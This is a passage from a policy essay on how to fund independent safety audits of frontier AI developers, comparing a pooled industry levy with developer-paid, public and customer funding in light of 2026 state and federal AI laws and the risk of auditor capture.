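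Gujarat also had more auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, while only a handful of organizations have evaluated a frontier developer from the inside. With three qualified evaluators, random assignment protects less, and the people doing the rechecks may be friends or former colleagues of those they check. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work, which would save time but let the two sides grow closer.

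Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI fund's findings would have less effect if the authority that received them could only impose a small fine.

### The law at the end of 2026

Illinois has gone furthest among the US states. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after the state House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

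The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

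The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety rules, including its rules for models that only its staff use. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those rules are good enough. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents but may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It then has 30 days to publish the report with "appropriate redactions" for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The copy that goes to the state has the same redactions.

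A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million pays for about 13 minutes of computing. A large developer would probably fear the bad publicity more than the fine.

The Illinois law already includes part of a pooled levy, because large developers must share the state's cost of administering the law. But the state can't use this fee to pay for the audits. If legislators allowed that and had a separate body choose the auditor, Illinois would have most of the design that Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

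California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to approve "independent verification organizations". The law doesn't require anyone to hire one. An approved organization may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

A company might still volunteer for an audit because courts can treat it as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from AI. But a company that expects a bad report can choose not to have an audit. The governor also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The registry may help companies find a competent auditor, but they can still look for a lenient one.

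The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, a congressional bill from July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in October. Licensing would limit who may do the assessments, but developers could still shop among the licensed assessors unless the law also takes that choice away from them.

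A separate federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection could encourage them to publish criticism, since a developer couldn't sue them for an honest mistake. It would also remove one penalty for careless work.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who needs an assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
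|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody | Whoever wants an assessment | Usually the company assessed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Unknown, from a licensed list | Unknown |
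| Levy proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | No law yet | Whoever the law names | The fund | Companies, through a compulsory fee |

The two state laws ban payment for a good result, the crudest form of influence. But developers can still shop for a lenient assessor, as banks did for credit ratings before 2008. The federal government could also override the state laws. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Anthropic's draft bill would override the Illinois law.

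### Five payers or five thousand

A levy is much cheaper to collect in a concentrated industry. Suppose a fund needs $60 million a year and spends $20,000 per payer on paperwork and enforcement. Collecting from five developers would cost $100,000. Collecting from 300 would cost $6 million, a tenth of the money raised. Collecting $12,000 from each of 5,000 small companies would cost $100 million, which is more than the levy would raise.

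But a fund with few payers depends heavily on each of them. If five developers shared the $60 million in proportion to the computing power they used at the end of 2025, OpenAI would pay about $17 million, Google $15.5 million, Anthropic $11.6 million, Meta $9.8 million and SpaceX $6.1 million. If OpenAI challenged the levy in court and withheld its share for two years, the fund would need a reserve of $34 million to carry on as before. With 300 equal payers, it would need only $400,000 to cover the same dispute with one of them.

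Olson's condition also applies to lobbying against a levy. Suppose a $50 million political campaign, about what the two rival AI networks spent in the 2026 primaries, would certainly abolish the levy. A company that paid $17 million a year would recover the cost in about three years. If the levy raised $300 million, the same company would pay $85 million and recover the cost in seven months. If a hundred equal companies shared the $300 million, each would save only $3 million a year and wait almost 17 years, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Companies that value the oversight would have less reason to fight the levy, but abolishing one large enough to fund thorough work would also save them more.

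A one-off payment would reduce this risk. At a 5% annual return, an endowment of $1.2 billion would produce $60 million a year indefinitely. That equals about eleven days of Anthropic's spending on computing. The companies could no longer threaten to stop paying, although a legislature could still change how the fund worked.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies set up such a fund without waiting for a law. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, and donors could add to the fund. An independent non-profit would run it, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

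This would separate payment from choice much as a levy does, and companies could start it quickly. But any of them could leave after a harsh report. Others could free-ride by never joining, so the plan has a better chance in Olson's intermediate group than among hundreds of small developers.

Open-weight developers are the hardest to charge. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below the $500 million threshold for Illinois's audit rule. A US fund would also struggle to collect from a Chinese company with few American assets, and it couldn't bill an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy of a model.

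Concentration in cloud computing could help fund oversight. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 61% of the world's cloud spending. A fee on the AI computing they sell would raise money from users of both open and closed models. The fee would not cover private computers or foreign clouds, and it would give the three companies the influence that comes with being the main payers.

The fund could also test an open model without charging its developer. A fund with an annual income of $60 million could spend 5% of it on one $3 million assessment of a model like GLM-5.3 each year. Closed developers might object to paying for tests on a competitor's model, but they would benefit if the tests exposed its faults.

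### Taxpayers and customers

Public funding works equally well with any number of developers, and it avoids the need to find the right companies to charge. An evaluator with a budget of $60 million a year costs 150 million taxpayers an average of 40 cents each, and no taxpayer can threaten it by refusing to pay. The evaluator can look for lobbying, abuse of market power and harm to outsiders, which a developer gains nothing by exposing.

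However, a publicly funded evaluator has, in effect, one payer. A legislature that dislikes its reports can cut the evaluator's whole budget, and a government that relies on a developer's models may not welcome criticism of them. Kalkar and colleagues also warn about the salary caps on government staff, which make it hard to hire people developers also want. A mix of public money and a levy, as at the Health Effects Institute, would make the evaluator less dependent on either, though if each supplied half, losing one would still cost it $30 million.

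Customers have a better reason than developers to want an accurate report. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, as one would expect if its fees were affecting its judgment.

Customers can free-ride on each other. Suppose 10,000 businesses would each gain $12,000 from a report that costs $60 million. Together they would gain twice its cost. If 6,000 of them wait to read about the results in the news, the other 4,000 will pay at most $48 million, and nobody will write the report. Customers also have little reason to pay for tests that protect only strangers.

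A few big buyers could do better, because a bank or government department that spends heavily on AI can insist on an independent assessment before signing a contract. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that agree to an assessment, though they think this would need stronger liability laws. Customer payment therefore works better when buyers are concentrated, unlike a levy, which benefits from having few sellers.

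### Objections to a levy

Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a model whenever its developer updates it, and leading laboratories each release a new model about every two months. At that rate, five developers would need 30 assessments a year, which would cost $90 million at $3 million each. Anthropic spends about that much on computing every 20 hours.

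Delay could cost the companies more. If every assessment took six weeks and began only when a model was finished, a developer that produced a new model every two months would spend most of the year waiting. Evaluators could avoid much of this delay by starting during training, as some embedded evaluators already plan to do.

A flat fee of $12 million could ruin a start-up while barely affecting Google. The fund could instead charge 0.1% of revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $600 million would then pay $100,000, and one with $50 billion would pay $49.5 million. Small developers would pay nothing, but the fund could still test any of their models that looked dangerous. They might welcome the testing, since a good report from the evaluators who also test Google's models would help an unknown company find customers.

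A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. If only three organizations can do a job and two have conflicts of interest, the fund has no real choice. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the budget for training, shared methods and new evaluators, and introduce requirements gradually. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, which is little time to build a profession.

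The most serious objection is that companies could capture the fund itself. They could press for a small budget, lobby over who runs it or hire its staff. Even the PCAOB has been vulnerable. The audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through people it had hired from the board. This undermined the inspections, which are a deterrent only if firms can't predict them. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and other misconduct.

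The design by Kalkar and colleagues makes capture harder by dividing the work. One body approves evaluators, another assigns and pays them, and a public authority approves the budget. A company would have to influence several institutions to control a finding. But a few developers might employ most of the people qualified to run those institutions. California's law requires engineers from competing AI companies to sit on the groups that advise on its standards. Their knowledge is useful, but they will help decide how outsiders judge their employers.

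A levy could also make oversight too dependent on one fund. Suppose the companies have a 10% chance of capturing the fund and a 30% chance of capturing any one evaluator outside it. If every evaluator depends on the fund, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. Three outside evaluators would have only a 2.7% chance of all failing if the companies had to capture each one separately. A government that introduces a levy therefore has good reason to leave room for donor-funded evaluators such as METR, and to make developers give some of them access too.
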